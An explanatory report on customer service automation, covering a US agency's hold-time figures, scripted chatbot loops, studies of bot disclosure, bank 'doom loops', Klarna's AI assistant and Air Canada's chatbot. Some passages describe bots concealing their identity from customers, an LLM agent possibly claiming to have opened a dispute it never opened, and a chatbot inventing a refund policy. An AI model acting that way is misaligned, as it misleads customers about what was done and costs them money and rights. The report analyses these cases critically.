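| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average | 13 minutes | 30 minutes | 7 minutes |
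| Average wait on hold | 51 minutes | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 minutes | 152 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Share counted as zero (inferred) | 75% | 70% | 63% |
| Average with callback waits included (inferred) | 95 minutes | 137 minutes | 46 minutes |

The inferred shares are probably a little low because the calculation ignores people who hold for a while before accepting a callback. Someone who holds for ten minutes first adds those ten minutes to the published average. Over the whole year, employees handled 23.8 million calls by callback and 9.3 million from callers who held, so callbacks made up 72%. With that share, the September average would be 50 minutes.

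The table also supports the agency's claim that waits got shorter. Counting callbacks as zero made the published average far too low, but between October and September that average fell by 45% and the recalculated one fell by 51%.

Waiting an hour for a callback is less annoying than spending an hour on hold, because the caller can cook dinner or go back to work. A fair measure of annoyance would fall between 7 and 46 minutes. But the delay matters more than the annoyance to someone who needs to know by noon whether a payment is coming. Callers also have to be free when the phone rings, and the agency doesn't give them an estimated time when they accept a callback. The agency could avoid this argument by publishing both waits, as it did for part of 2025.

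### Calls that ended without service

About 25 million of the 93.5 million calls that year ended without any service. Some callers hung up in the queue, some missed three attempts to call them back, and others got a busy message. The agency also cancels any callbacks it hasn't made by the end of the day, so those people have to call again. The average wait time excludes all of these calls.

In September 2025, callers who abandoned the queue had waited an average of 22 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for those who got through. Leaving out the callers who gave up therefore removes some of the longest waits. The 25 million are calls, not people, so someone who gave up twice on Monday and got through on Tuesday accounts for two of them.

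### What improved, and at what cost

The auditors recalculated the agency's monthly figures, found them accurate, and concluded that service had improved over the year. Both findings can be true despite the problems above, because "accurate" here means that the agency applied its own definitions correctly.

Much of the improvement came from better technology. The old phone system could hold about 12,000 calls across all its queues before callers heard busy messages, while some single queues on the new system can hold up to 40,000. In July 2025 the agency also began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the 800 number, and the published average wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5.

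On days when those employees answer phones, they don't serve visitors to their offices. Managers told the auditors they had seen no major problems in the offices, but the auditors didn't check. The IRS's experience suggests they should, since the IRS also improved its phone figures by borrowing staff from work the figures didn't cover.

The public has had trouble following this because the agency kept changing what it published. In March 2025 its website added 13 measures, including the average wait for a callback. By July it had removed all measures except the average speed of answer, the number and share of calls handled by automation, total customers served, and the share of calls answered within various times. Agency staff said the choices reflected what each leader thought mattered most, and the agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year.

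### Customers served by automation

The agency reported serving 68 million callers in fiscal year 2025, 65% more than the year before. Automation handled nearly 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000. The new automation included a chatbot that answers 74 common questions by phone.

These figures imply that automation accounts for the entire increase. A 65% rise to 68 million means the agency served about 41 million callers in fiscal year 2024. Automation would have handled fewer than 4 million of those, leaving roughly 37 million for employees, compared with 33 million in 2025. The comparison is rough because the agency used a different phone system in 2024 and the auditors didn't verify that year's data. For part of fiscal year 2025, the agency also counted automated responses instead of calls, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then about office hours counted twice.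 It corrected this in April.

The larger uncertainty is whether these callers got what they needed. The agency counts a call as served by automation if the caller gets a response or completes a task and doesn't go on to an employee. It assumes these calls were resolved, so it counts a caller who hears the wrong answer and hangs up the same as one who hears the right answer.

A survey could help tell them apart, but the agency offers its post-call survey only to people who have spoken to an employee. Of those who responded, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. The agency did not survey callers after the 34.7 million calls that automation handled, just over half of all those it says it served. Callers can leave feedback on the website, but those who phoned because they don't use the internet are unlikely to do so. The agency could add one question at the end of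 each automated call and check how many callers phone again from the same number within a week.

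## Scripted chatbots in shops and banks

Shops, banks and phone companies were using scripted chatbots to answer customers' typed messages about a decade before Social Security added a chatbot to its phone line.

### How a scripted chatbot handles a message

Suppose a customer types "I was charged twice for the blue jacket." The simplest bots search the message for keywords, such as "charged." Others use a classifier trained on past messages to score how well the message fits each "intent," the industry's term for a customer's reason for getting in touch. The classifier might give "payment problem" 0.72 and "refund status" 0.15. If the top score passes a threshold, say 0.6, the bot starts the script for that intent.

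Most scripts need details, such as an order number or an amount, which designers call slots. The bot looks for them in the message, asks for any that are missing, searches the company's records and puts the result into a prewritten reply. If no intent passes the threshold, the bot sends a fallback reply, usually a request to rephrase. Raising the threshold reduces wrong answers but produces more fallbacks.

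Loops start when the bot fails to recognize a customer's problem and asks them to rephrase it. The bot runs the new message through the same classifier, with the same list of intents, so rephrasing only helps customers whose problems are on the list. If 80 out of 100 customers have listed problems, and the bot recognizes a listed problem 75% of the time at each attempt, it will recognize 60 problems on the first attempt and 15 on the second. Of the 25 customers left, 20 will have problems that aren't on the list.

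| After attempt | Customers still stuck | Of those, problem not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 50% |
| 2 | 25 | 80% |
| 3 | 21 | 94% |

By the third time a scripted bot asks customers to rephrase, it is wasting the time of almost everyone remaining. Its list of problems is also likely to leave out unusual ones. For *Customer Service Operations*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025) interviewed staff at BlackBeltHelp, which runs help desks for colleges. Its engineers train a bot on the most frequent questions first and add rarer ones gradually.

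Slots can cause loops too. If the script requires an order number and the customer paid cash in a shop, the bot keeps asking for a number she doesn't have, much as a telephone menu repeats its options until the caller presses a key. A company can end both kinds of loop by offering to transfer the customer to a person after the second failure. But each transfer lowers the containment rate, so a manager with a containment target has a reason not to offer one.

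### The messaging bots of 2016

In April 2016 Facebook opened its Messenger app to companies' chatbots, two weeks after Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promoted bots as the next kind of app. This let people order flowers or follow the news by messaging a bot.

Many of these bots disappointed their users. TOPBOTS, a trade site, lists bots that misunderstood simple commands, gave unhelpful replies or made needless small talk. Even a bot that worked could be slower than a website, where a customer can look at 20 bouquets on one page and tap the one she likes. An empty text box also doesn't show her what the bot can do, so she is likely to ask for something it wasn't scripted to handle. Facebook's own assistant, M, relied on human staff for many requests, and the company closed it in January 2018.

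Customer service bots outlasted the fashion for chatbots. A shopper who dislikes a bot that sells flowers can use the website instead, but someone with a billing problem has to use whatever channel the company offers, and using a bot saves the company money on wages.

### Telling customers that the caller is a bot

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, tested whether people buy less from a bot when they know it is a bot. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a bot or a human worker. The bots' calls followed a fixed structure. Some bots never disclosed that they were bots, while others did so at the start or only after the conversation, according to RTInsights' *Credible Chatbots Outperform Humans* (2019).

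Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by about 80%, which implies that disclosed bots sold slightly less than inexperienced workers.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, had much shorter calls, and rated the bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a bias against machines, since the bot was just as competent whether or not customers knew what it was. But hanging up may also have been sensible. Bot calls cost a company almost nothing, so it can call everyone on its list, and getting a call is poor evidence that the offer suits the customer.

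The result gave companies a commercial reason to hide their bots. *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), an article from Luo's own university, Temple, added in its headline the condition that the company doesn't reveal the bot. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss of sales, but by then the customer has less use for the information. The Indian call centers that told agents to pose as Americans had relied on the same kind of concealment.

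The 80% figure probably doesn't apply to customer service. Luo's customers hadn't asked for a call and lost little by ending it, whereas someone with a missing parcel wants an answer. The effect also varies widely among outbound calls. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform to different versions of a voice bot that offered them work. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a bot made drivers only about 11% less likely to respond. Adding filler words and interjections to the bot's speech made them more likely to respond, even when the bot identified itself, so a company can make a bot pleasant to talk to without passing it off as a person.

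Bots are also worse than skilled people at some kinds of calls. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones with borrowers who had missed a payment. Handing the calls to people after six days closed much of the gap. A year later, though, borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people.

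### Humanlike bots and angry customers

Many companies give a customer service bot a name and a face. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, studied when this backfires. They began with 461,689 chats from 2016 and 2017 between a mobile phone company's bot and its customers in one European country. The bot had a woman's name, a cartoon portrait and a profile page listing its likes and dislikes. The software also recorded a confidence score for its interpretation of each message, and these scores averaged 73%. Customers rated only 7.5% of the chats, giving an average of 2.2 stars out of five.

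The researchers counted how often customers typed the bot's name, as a sign that they were treating it like a person, and how many angry words they used. Angry customers who used the name more gave lower ratings, but using the name made no difference to ratings among customers who used no angry words. Typing a name is a loose measure of how human a bot seems, and a bad chat can make a customer angry, so the team followed up with four online experiments.

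Participants read a story about trouble with a camera purchase and then used a simulated chat. Some dealt with "the Automated Customer Service Center" and others with "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant," which had a face and wrote in the first person. The results below are from chats that ended without clearly solving the problem.

| Participants' mood in the story | Measure | Plain bot | "Jamie" |
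|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Satisfaction (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Neutral | Satisfaction (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Sad | Satisfaction (1–5) | 1.90 | 2.53 |
| Angry | Opinion of the company (1–7) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Angry | Willingness to buy (1–7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for neutral participants. But the "neutral" story in the satisfaction experiment wasn't very calm. In a pretest, readers expected it to make them feel anger and frustration at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.1 for the angry version. The stories in the experiment on willingness to buy were further apart, at 3.6 and 5.5, and the humanlike bot again did worse only with angry participants.

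Crolic and colleagues think a name and a face raise expectations that the bot then fails to meet, and that angry people punish the company for it. Before the chat, participants expected more of Jamie, the bot with a name and face (5.5 out of 7), than of the plain bot (4.9). Afterwards they rated the two about equally, at 3.9 and 4.1. The researchers couldn't show statistically that expectations mattered more to angry people than to calm ones, but two other results support their explanation. The name and face did no harm when the bot clearly solved the problem, or when Jamie warned participants beforehand that it was "just a bot" and that they shouldn't get their hopes up.

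The participants only imagined the trouble with the camera, so real anger might produce larger effects. Either way, a company can easily remove the cartoon face from its complaints page and keep it for questions about opening hours.

### Why people avoid a bot that stands before a queue

Customers may also avoid a bot because they expect to end up in the queue for a person anyway. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) surveyed 400 people about a recent customer service contact. Of those who had used a chatbot, 77–79% waited less than a minute, compared with 24–33% of those who had used a live agent. But the chatbots resolved only 34–42% of requests, while agents resolved 79–87%.

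The researchers turned this choice into an experiment. A customer who chooses an agent waits in line for a time w and then spends a time s being served. A customer who chooses the bot spends a time b with it. The bot succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, she still has to wait for an agent. Her expected times are

agent: w + s

bot: b + (1 − p)(w + s).

If each stage takes 20 seconds, the agent takes 40 seconds. A bot that succeeds half the time also takes 40 seconds on average, and one that succeeds three-quarters of the time takes 30. Participants made 33 choices between a bot and an agent, with varying times and success rates, then waited through three of them in real time before being paid. Someone who only wanted to save time would have picked the bot in about half of the choices.

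People chose the chatbot option less often, mostly for reasons unrelated to its being a bot. In one version, the options had no "chatbot" or "live agent" labels, and the two-stage option always had two stages whose lengths participants knew. They still chose it only about 4.5 times out of 11. Adding the risk of failure lowered that number further. Calling the first stage a chatbot made a clear difference only when the researchers doubled all the durations. When the bot and agent worked identically, about half of participants chose each.

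Kagan and colleagues call this reluctance "gatekeeper aversion." Many customers who say they hate chatbots may mainly hate having to explain a problem twice. But the experiments probably understate how much people dislike the bots themselves, because most participants clicked through prompts in both channels. When a real person staffed the agent's chat, use of the bot fell by another seven percentage points.

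They also tested or simulated three remedies:

- **Showing the average total time for each option** raised use of the bot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long, but had little effect when they were short.
- **Having the bot admit when it couldn't help**, instead of always proposing a solution, raised its use by five to ten points in choices where it saved time, but only when waits were short.
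- **Giving customers priority in the agents' queue after the bot failed** cut staffing costs by 11.5–14.7% in a simulation. The simulated customers waited 10% less than those who had gone straight to an agent.

All three together saved up to 19.7%, but only in a model of a moderately busy center, so a company should test the savings before it cuts staff. The savings also don't account for a drawback of priority. A customer who knows the bot can't help her must either waste time with it or let others go ahead of her.

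In another survey, Dada and colleagues found that customers preferred a warm transfer to a human agent even when it meant a longer wait, but chatbots of the time usually made customers start again. Their mathematical model suggests that a bot can improve service if human agents spend the time it frees on harder problems. A company loses this benefit if it uses all of that time to cut jobs.

### Which of these findings carry over to LLM agents

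An LLM agent doesn't need a fixed list of intents, so it should send fewer customers into rephrasing loops. In T-Tech's trial, the scripted bot closed 63.3% of conversations without an operator, and the LLM agent closed 80.8%. If all of those conversations had solved the customer's problem, switching to the LLM agent would cut the expected time in the 20-second example from 35 seconds to 28. The real gain is smaller because some of those customers came back. Kagan's results suggest that people will become more willing to use a bot as it succeeds more often.

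Customers can still get stuck in loops with an LLM agent. If the agent has no tool for issuing refunds, it can understand a refund request but only apologize in different words each time the customer repeats it. It may also be worse than a scripted bot at admitting its limits. A scripted bot sends a fallback message when it finds no matching intent, whereas an LLM can write a plausible answer to anything. This resembles the version of Kagan's bot that always proposed a solution, right or wrong, which people chose less often when waits were short. Fluent writing might also raise expectations, as Jamie's face did. Researchers could test this by repeating the camera experiments with an LLM.

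Customers were still wary in 2026. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the consultancy Gartner (2026), only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. *Human Is Gold* (Tatavarthy, Martuza and Thorbjørnsen, 2026) found that gold and platinum customers of airlines and banks reacted worse to chatbots than basic customers did, even when the outcome was the same. Neither result separates LLM agents from older bots, and a customer who got stuck in a chatbot's loop in 2019 may avoid a much better system today.

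### Banks and "doom loops"

A customer who gives up on a bank's chatbot can end up with a late fee or a damaged credit record. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees consumer lending and banking, examined this problem in *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023). It found that the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and that an estimated 98 million people had dealt with one in 2022. Much of the industry still relied on simple bots that followed decision trees or keywords.

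The CFPB also repeats a claim that chatbots save $8 billion a year, or about 70 cents per interaction. The claim comes from a 2017 forecast, so it is weak evidence of what banks saved.

The study quotes eight complaints that people sent to the bureau between 2020 and 2023. Several describe what it calls "doom loops," in which the bot repeats unhelpful replies and offers no way to reach a person. One person had received a notice from a debt collector about a debt they said they didn't owe, and every path through the chat led to a login page. "I don't have an account, how can I login?" they wrote. This is the same slot loop as in the jacket example. Another customer got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant on the day a credit card payment was due and expected a late fee. A third used an app that kept asking which account they meant.

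These complaints show how the bots failed but not how often. The CFPB doesn't give the number of complaints about chatbots, and eight cases among 98 million users are consistent with either a rare fault or a common one. Most people who get stuck never write to a federal agency, and those who get their balance quickly have no reason to. The bureau also relies on customers' descriptions of what happened and doesn't report the companies' side. To estimate how common the harm is, it would need a random sample of chat logs, matched with what later happened to each customer's account.

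The study's argument about incentives is stronger. Borrowers usually can't choose the company that services their mortgage, and nobody chooses a credit bureau. Even people who choose their bank rarely learn how good its customer service is until something goes wrong. So a bank can save money on support without losing many customers. In Dukes and Zhu's model, hassle is profitable under the same condition. The CFPB adds that automated systems may be less likely than people to waive a fee. It expects people with limited English to fare worst, because a bot that requires particular words is hardest for them to use.

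### Disputes that a bot doesn't recognize

A chatbot can also cause a bank to miss a legal claim. Under Regulation E, the US rule on debit cards and electronic transfers, a customer can report an error orally or in writing, without using legal terms. She generally has 60 days to do so from when the bank sends the statement. The bank then has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

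Suppose a bank customer types "I never bought anything from this shop." A trained employee would recognize a dispute. A scripted bot might match the message to "recent purchases" and show her a list that includes the charge she is complaining about. The CFPB warns about bots that repeat the record a customer says is wrong. If she closes the chat, the bank counts it as "contained," meaning handled without an employee. She may think she has disputed the charge, but nobody at the bank has begun to investigate it.

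In one complaint in the study, a customer asked a bank's chat service to open a dispute and was told that a credit would arrive within 48 hours. It didn't, and a second agent confirmed that the first had never opened the dispute. The second agent promised to open one but couldn't provide a case number, and 48 hours later there was still no dispute on the account. The customer calls them "agents," so they may have been people following a script. The CFPB says rigid scripts can cause both people and bots to miss a dispute.

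Banks can reduce the risk by setting a much lower threshold for messages that might be disputes, because a missed dispute can cost the customer the whole charge, while a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an employee's time. An LLM agent would probably recognize more of the ways people describe a charge they didn't make. But it could also say it has opened a dispute when it hasn't, so the bank's software should issue a case number only once the dispute is in its records.

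According to a footnote in the CFPB's chatbot study, the study creates no obligations for banks and isn't an official interpretation of any law. In May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents. The chatbot study was still on its website in July 2026 without a withdrawal notice, which is weak evidence that the current leaders share its concerns. Banks must investigate disputes regardless of the study's status, because federal law and Regulation E require it.

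## Klarna's AI assistant and the return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish lender best known for "buy now, pay later" plans, gave its customers an LLM agent built on OpenAI's models while many US banks still relied on scripted chatbots. In February 2024, Klarna announced that in its first month the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing as much work as 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to the year's profit.

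Fifteen months later, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had cared too much about cost and was recruiting people again. Klarna's own statements contradict each part of a popular version of the story, in which the company fired 700 people, found that the bot didn't work, and hired them back.

### Whose jobs the assistant took

"Klarna does not employ customer service agents ourselves," Siemiatkowski said in *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, a CBS News interview from soon after the announcement. Contractors employed the agents. He said Klarna usually needed about 3,000 agents and now needed a little over 2,000. The 700 was an estimate of how many more agents Klarna would have needed without the assistant.

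Two real reductions in Klarna's own staff probably contributed to the confusion. In 2022 it laid off about 800 people, none of them customer service agents, according to Siemiatkowski. It then stopped hiring in late 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left. The workforce fell from 5,527 employees in December 2022 to 3,422 two years later (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Klarna CEO*). The false version was still circulating in August 2026, when Chum (2026) published the Polish article *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 workers").

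Siemiatkowski has since said that nobody at Klarna lost their job (Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*). That may be true of the assistant's effect on Klarna's own employees, but it leaves out the contractors' staff. A contractor that loses 700 agents' worth of work can move those agents to another client or let them go, and Klarna does not appear to have published what happened to them.

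### What "700 agents" measures

Klarna hasn't explained how it converts conversations into a number of agents. Dividing 2.3 million by 700 gives about 3,300 conversations per agent per month. If each conversation took 11 minutes of an agent's undivided attention, they would add up to about 600 hours a month, almost four full-time jobs. The 11 minutes therefore probably include time when the agent was serving other customers, since chat agents often handle several at once. Many of the assistant's conversations may also have been so simple that an agent would have needed much less time.

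Klarna's staffing also suggests that the assistant took the easier work, since it handled two-thirds of chats but reduced the need for agents by only about a quarter. Part of the difference may be due to agents who did work other than chat.

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski gave Kantrowitz a second pair of figures, which implies a very different conversion rate.

| | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
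| Monthly volume | 2.3 million conversations | 1.3 million "errands" |
| Equivalent agents | 700 | 800 |
| Monthly volume per equivalent agent | 3,300 | 1,600 |

A customer may need several conversations to resolve one issue, which could explain the whole gap. The assistant had also begun handling harder tasks, such as explaining to customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service, and those would take a person longer. But without knowing how the figures were calculated, an outsider can't tell how much of the rise from 700 to 800 came from extra work and how much from a change in counting.

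Klarna also didn't say what counted as a "handled" chat. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024, found that it recited Klarna's help pages accurately and quickly passed him to a person. "It acts basically as a filter to get to customer support," he wrote, as quoted in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). One person's test can't show how often such handoffs happened, but if Klarna counted those chats among the 2.3 million, the assistant's containment rate was lower than two-thirds, and its resolution rate lower still.

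### Repeat inquiries, satisfaction and speed

The 25% drop in repeat inquiries is potentially Klarna's best evidence, because it relates to whether customers got their problems solved. Klarna attributed the drop to the assistant's greater accuracy. But the company didn't publish the number of repeat inquiries, the period in which a second contact counted as a repeat, or which customers it compared.

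An assistant that is no better than human agents could produce the same result by taking the easy questions. Suppose two-thirds of questions are easy, and 9% of those lead to a repeat contact, compared with 18% of hard ones. Agents who answer everything will have a repeat rate of 12%. If the assistant then takes all the easy questions and does as well as the agents did, its rate will be 9%, which is 25% lower. The agents' rate will rise to 18% because they now answer only hard questions, and the overall rate will stay at 12%.

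This objection fails if Klarna compared all its customers before and after the launch. A fall in the overall rate would then be a real improvement, although other changes at the same time might have caused some of it. The assistant had also been live for only a month, so the data would not include a customer who waited six weeks for a refund and then wrote again.

T-Tech's randomized trial avoided these problems, and its LLM agent had 15% fewer repeat contacts than the scripted bot, so Klarna's 25% reduction isn't implausible. However, Klarna compared its assistant with people, who are harder to outperform than a scripted bot.

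The satisfaction claim has a similar weakness. If human agents were answering harder questions and still got the same scores as the assistant, they might well have scored higher on the same questions. The speed claim is more convincing, because software replies faster than a person with several chats open, but a two-minute chat benefits only customers who got an answer.

In May 2025, Klarna was still quoting the same 25% figure and the same drop from 11 minutes to two. A spokesperson also told CX Dive, a trade site, that response times had improved by 82%, which is just that drop expressed as a percentage.

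### How much Klarna saved

Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for contractors in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. That difference leaves out the cost of building and running the assistant, and it would overstate the savings if Klarna had budgeted too much for contractors.

When Klarna filed to go public in 2025, it put the assistant's savings for 2024 at $39 million. The Information, a technology news site, called this small for a company with $2.9 billion in total expenses. That comparison is a little unfair, because a customer service bot can only reduce spending on customer service.

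The accounts for that spending are a better test. According to Fintech Takes, a newsletter that examined the filing, Klarna's customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The cost fell by 16% in the year before the assistant launched and by 15% in the year after, so there is no sign that the assistant sped up the savings. It may still have saved what Klarna said, because costs might have stopped falling without it.

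Klarna's customer service and operations cost was rising again by the third quarter of 2025, to $50 million from $42 million a year earlier, according to CX Dive. On the same earnings call, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Both claims can be true, because Klarna had 32% more active users than a year before, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

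### What changed in 2025

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organizing customer service and that the result was "lower quality." He said customers should always be able to reach a person. Klarna had started a pilot with two human agents, who could work remotely and choose their own hours, an arrangement he compared to driving for Uber.

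According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped this workforce would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna still used through contractors. The plan was therefore mainly to replace contracted agents with freelancers. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from these freelancers, still wasn't replacing employees who left. A week later, Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that headlines about a retreat were wrong. The assistant still handled two-thirds of chats, the same share as in its first month, and was starting to take on problems that Klarna used to escalate.

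Klarna's outsourced agents may also have contributed to the quality problem, because they may have lacked knowledge and authority, as many offshored agents did. Once the assistant had taken the simple questions, they would have spent more of their time on the difficult ones they were least equipped to handle. Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that he wanted people who understood the company better for those conversations.

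Klarna has not published any measure of the drop in quality that Siemiatkowski admitted. That same month, Klarna said in its earnings report that customer satisfaction had held steady after the launch. Both statements may be true, because average satisfaction can hold steady even if it falls among the minority of customers with complicated problems. Klarna could settle the matter by publishing satisfaction and repeat-contact rates for each type of problem, before and after the launch.

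In September 2025, Siemiatkowski said Klarna had "over indexed" on using AI to cut costs and had spent six months correcting course, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025). He was speaking about the whole company, which had also used AI for marketing and dropped outside software suppliers. Klarna had just over two dozen job openings at the time.

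### Klarna at the end of 2026

By February 2026, Klarna was recruiting its most enthusiastic customers as part-time agents. Siemiatkowski said their satisfaction scores were "through the roof," though he gave no figures. He said everyone who wants a person should get one, and that this was what "VIP service" would look like. It isn't clear from his remarks whether every customer can reach a person or only the most valuable ones.

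Klarna has continued to shrink its own staff. In its results for the end of 2025, it reported that headcount had fallen 49% since 2022 while revenue had risen 104%. Klarna (2026) later put revenue per employee at nearly $1.4 million, four times the 2022 level. These figures are almost no evidence of how well the customer service assistant works, because the agents it replaced worked for contractors and never counted as Klarna employees. Revenue per employee would be the same if the assistant had failed completely and Klarna had sent every chat back to contractors.

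In November 2026 the company introduced a second assistant, which shops, books restaurants and arranges returns through WhatsApp and iMessage. At launch only a small group of users had access, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). Two and a half years after its first announcement, Klarna was giving AI more to do and had also begun to rebuild its human support. Like the postal and tax agencies, it had published plenty of numbers about volume and very few about solved problems, but it has no inspector general to check its figures, as those agencies do.

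### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia's case is closer to the popular story about Klarna, because the bank did try to cut its own staff. In July 2025 it told 45 customer service workers that it no longer needed their jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs weren't redundant, and let the workers keep them.

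Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), a Chinese business site's article about companies that regret such cuts, also reports that calls to staff rose after the launch. Calls may have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot, and might have risen further without it, but neither possibility would have justified cutting the jobs, since the bank needed enough people for the calls it was getting.

Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week was hard to reconcile with 45 jobs. If each of the 45 workers spent 30 hours a week on calls, they spent 1,350 hours in total. Removing 2,000 calls would save that much time only if the average call lasted about 40 minutes. At ten minutes a call, the bot would have saved the work of about 11 people.

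The bank reversed its decision within weeks because it had named particular jobs to cut, and the people who held them could see how busy the phones were. Klarna bought its agents' time from contractors and could reduce it without announcing layoffs. That gave Klarna more freedom to correct a mistake, but it also meant that nobody with inside knowledge had much reason to dispute its numbers.

### Helping agents instead of replacing them

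A company can also use an LLM to suggest replies that a human agent sends, edits or ignores. Researchers have tested this approach much more carefully than anyone outside Klarna has been able to test Klarna's assistant.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who provided chat support for a business software company as it gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average than those still waiting for it. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained most, and new agents who had used it for two months did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, perhaps because they accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written. Customers were also more polite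 to agents with the tool and asked for a manager less often.

The company chose who got the tool first, so differences between the groups could have influenced the results. Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, avoided this problem by running a randomized experiment at a meal-delivery company, with 138 agents and more than 250,000 chats. Suggested replies cut response times by 22% and raised the sentiment of customers' messages by 0.45 points on a five-point scale. For less experienced agents, response times fell by 70% and sentiment rose by 1.63 points. Sentiment measures how customers sound, so it can improve when an agent is quick and friendly but doesn't solve the problem.

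With both tools, a human agent stayed in the conversation and could spot a wrong suggestion before the customer saw it, and could take over without a handoff. This protection depends on the agent's attention, and an agent under pressure to keep chats short may send whatever the software proposes.

AI that helps human agents can also reduce jobs. If agents resolve 15% more problems per hour, 87 can do the work of 100. Klarna would then need about 390 fewer of its 3,000 agents, more than half the 700 it attributed to the assistant. Klarna had given its agents an AI "co-pilot" before it launched the assistant, which may help explain why its service costs were already falling.

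### How often companies rehire

Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, and only 20% said they had reduced agent numbers because of AI. In results from April 2026, Gartner (2026) found that 31% had made or were planning layoffs of frontline staff because of AI by early 2027, while 85% were giving agents more responsibilities. The 31% includes planned layoffs, so it doesn't show that cuts had become more common.

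Surveys about rehiring after AI job cuts have had very different results. Huxiu describes one from February 2026 by Careerminds, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. The firm surveyed 600 human resources staff who had taken part in layoffs in the previous year. Among companies that had cut jobs because of AI, 36% had restored more than half of those jobs and another 33% had restored between a quarter and a half. More than half of the companies had started rehiring within six months. But in a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, only 32% of companies that had cut jobs because of AI later restored the same or similar ones. Neither survey was limited to customer service, and both firms make money when people change jobs.

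The most quoted figure is a February forecast by Gartner (2026) that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Forrester, another research firm, expects companies to quietly reverse half of the layoffs they blamed on AI, in some cases by moving the jobs abroad or paying less. Gartner also said that economic conditions had influenced most of the recent cuts. A company that blamed AI for cuts caused by a weak economy, then rehired when the economy improved, would count toward Gartner's forecast even if its chatbot worked perfectly.

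Rehiring is therefore poor evidence that automation has failed. Klarna would count as a reversal in a survey that covered only whether companies had hired people after replacing agents with AI, even though its assistant still handled two-thirds of chats. A more useful survey would measure how much of the work went back to people, and whether customers with the same problems then had to contact the company less often.

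## Air Canada and Cursor: chatbots that invented company policy

When a chatbot answers customers directly, no human agent checks its replies first. Air Canada and Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, both ran chatbots that told customers about policies that didn't exist. One Air Canada customer took the airline to a tribunal, and some Cursor customers canceled their subscriptions.

### A refund for a bereavement fare

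Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people traveling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers could apply for the lower fare after traveling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out applying after travel.

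Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,640.36 and applied for a refund within a week. Three months later, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had made a note to update it. Air Canada still refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon.

Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. To prove negligent misrepresentation, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

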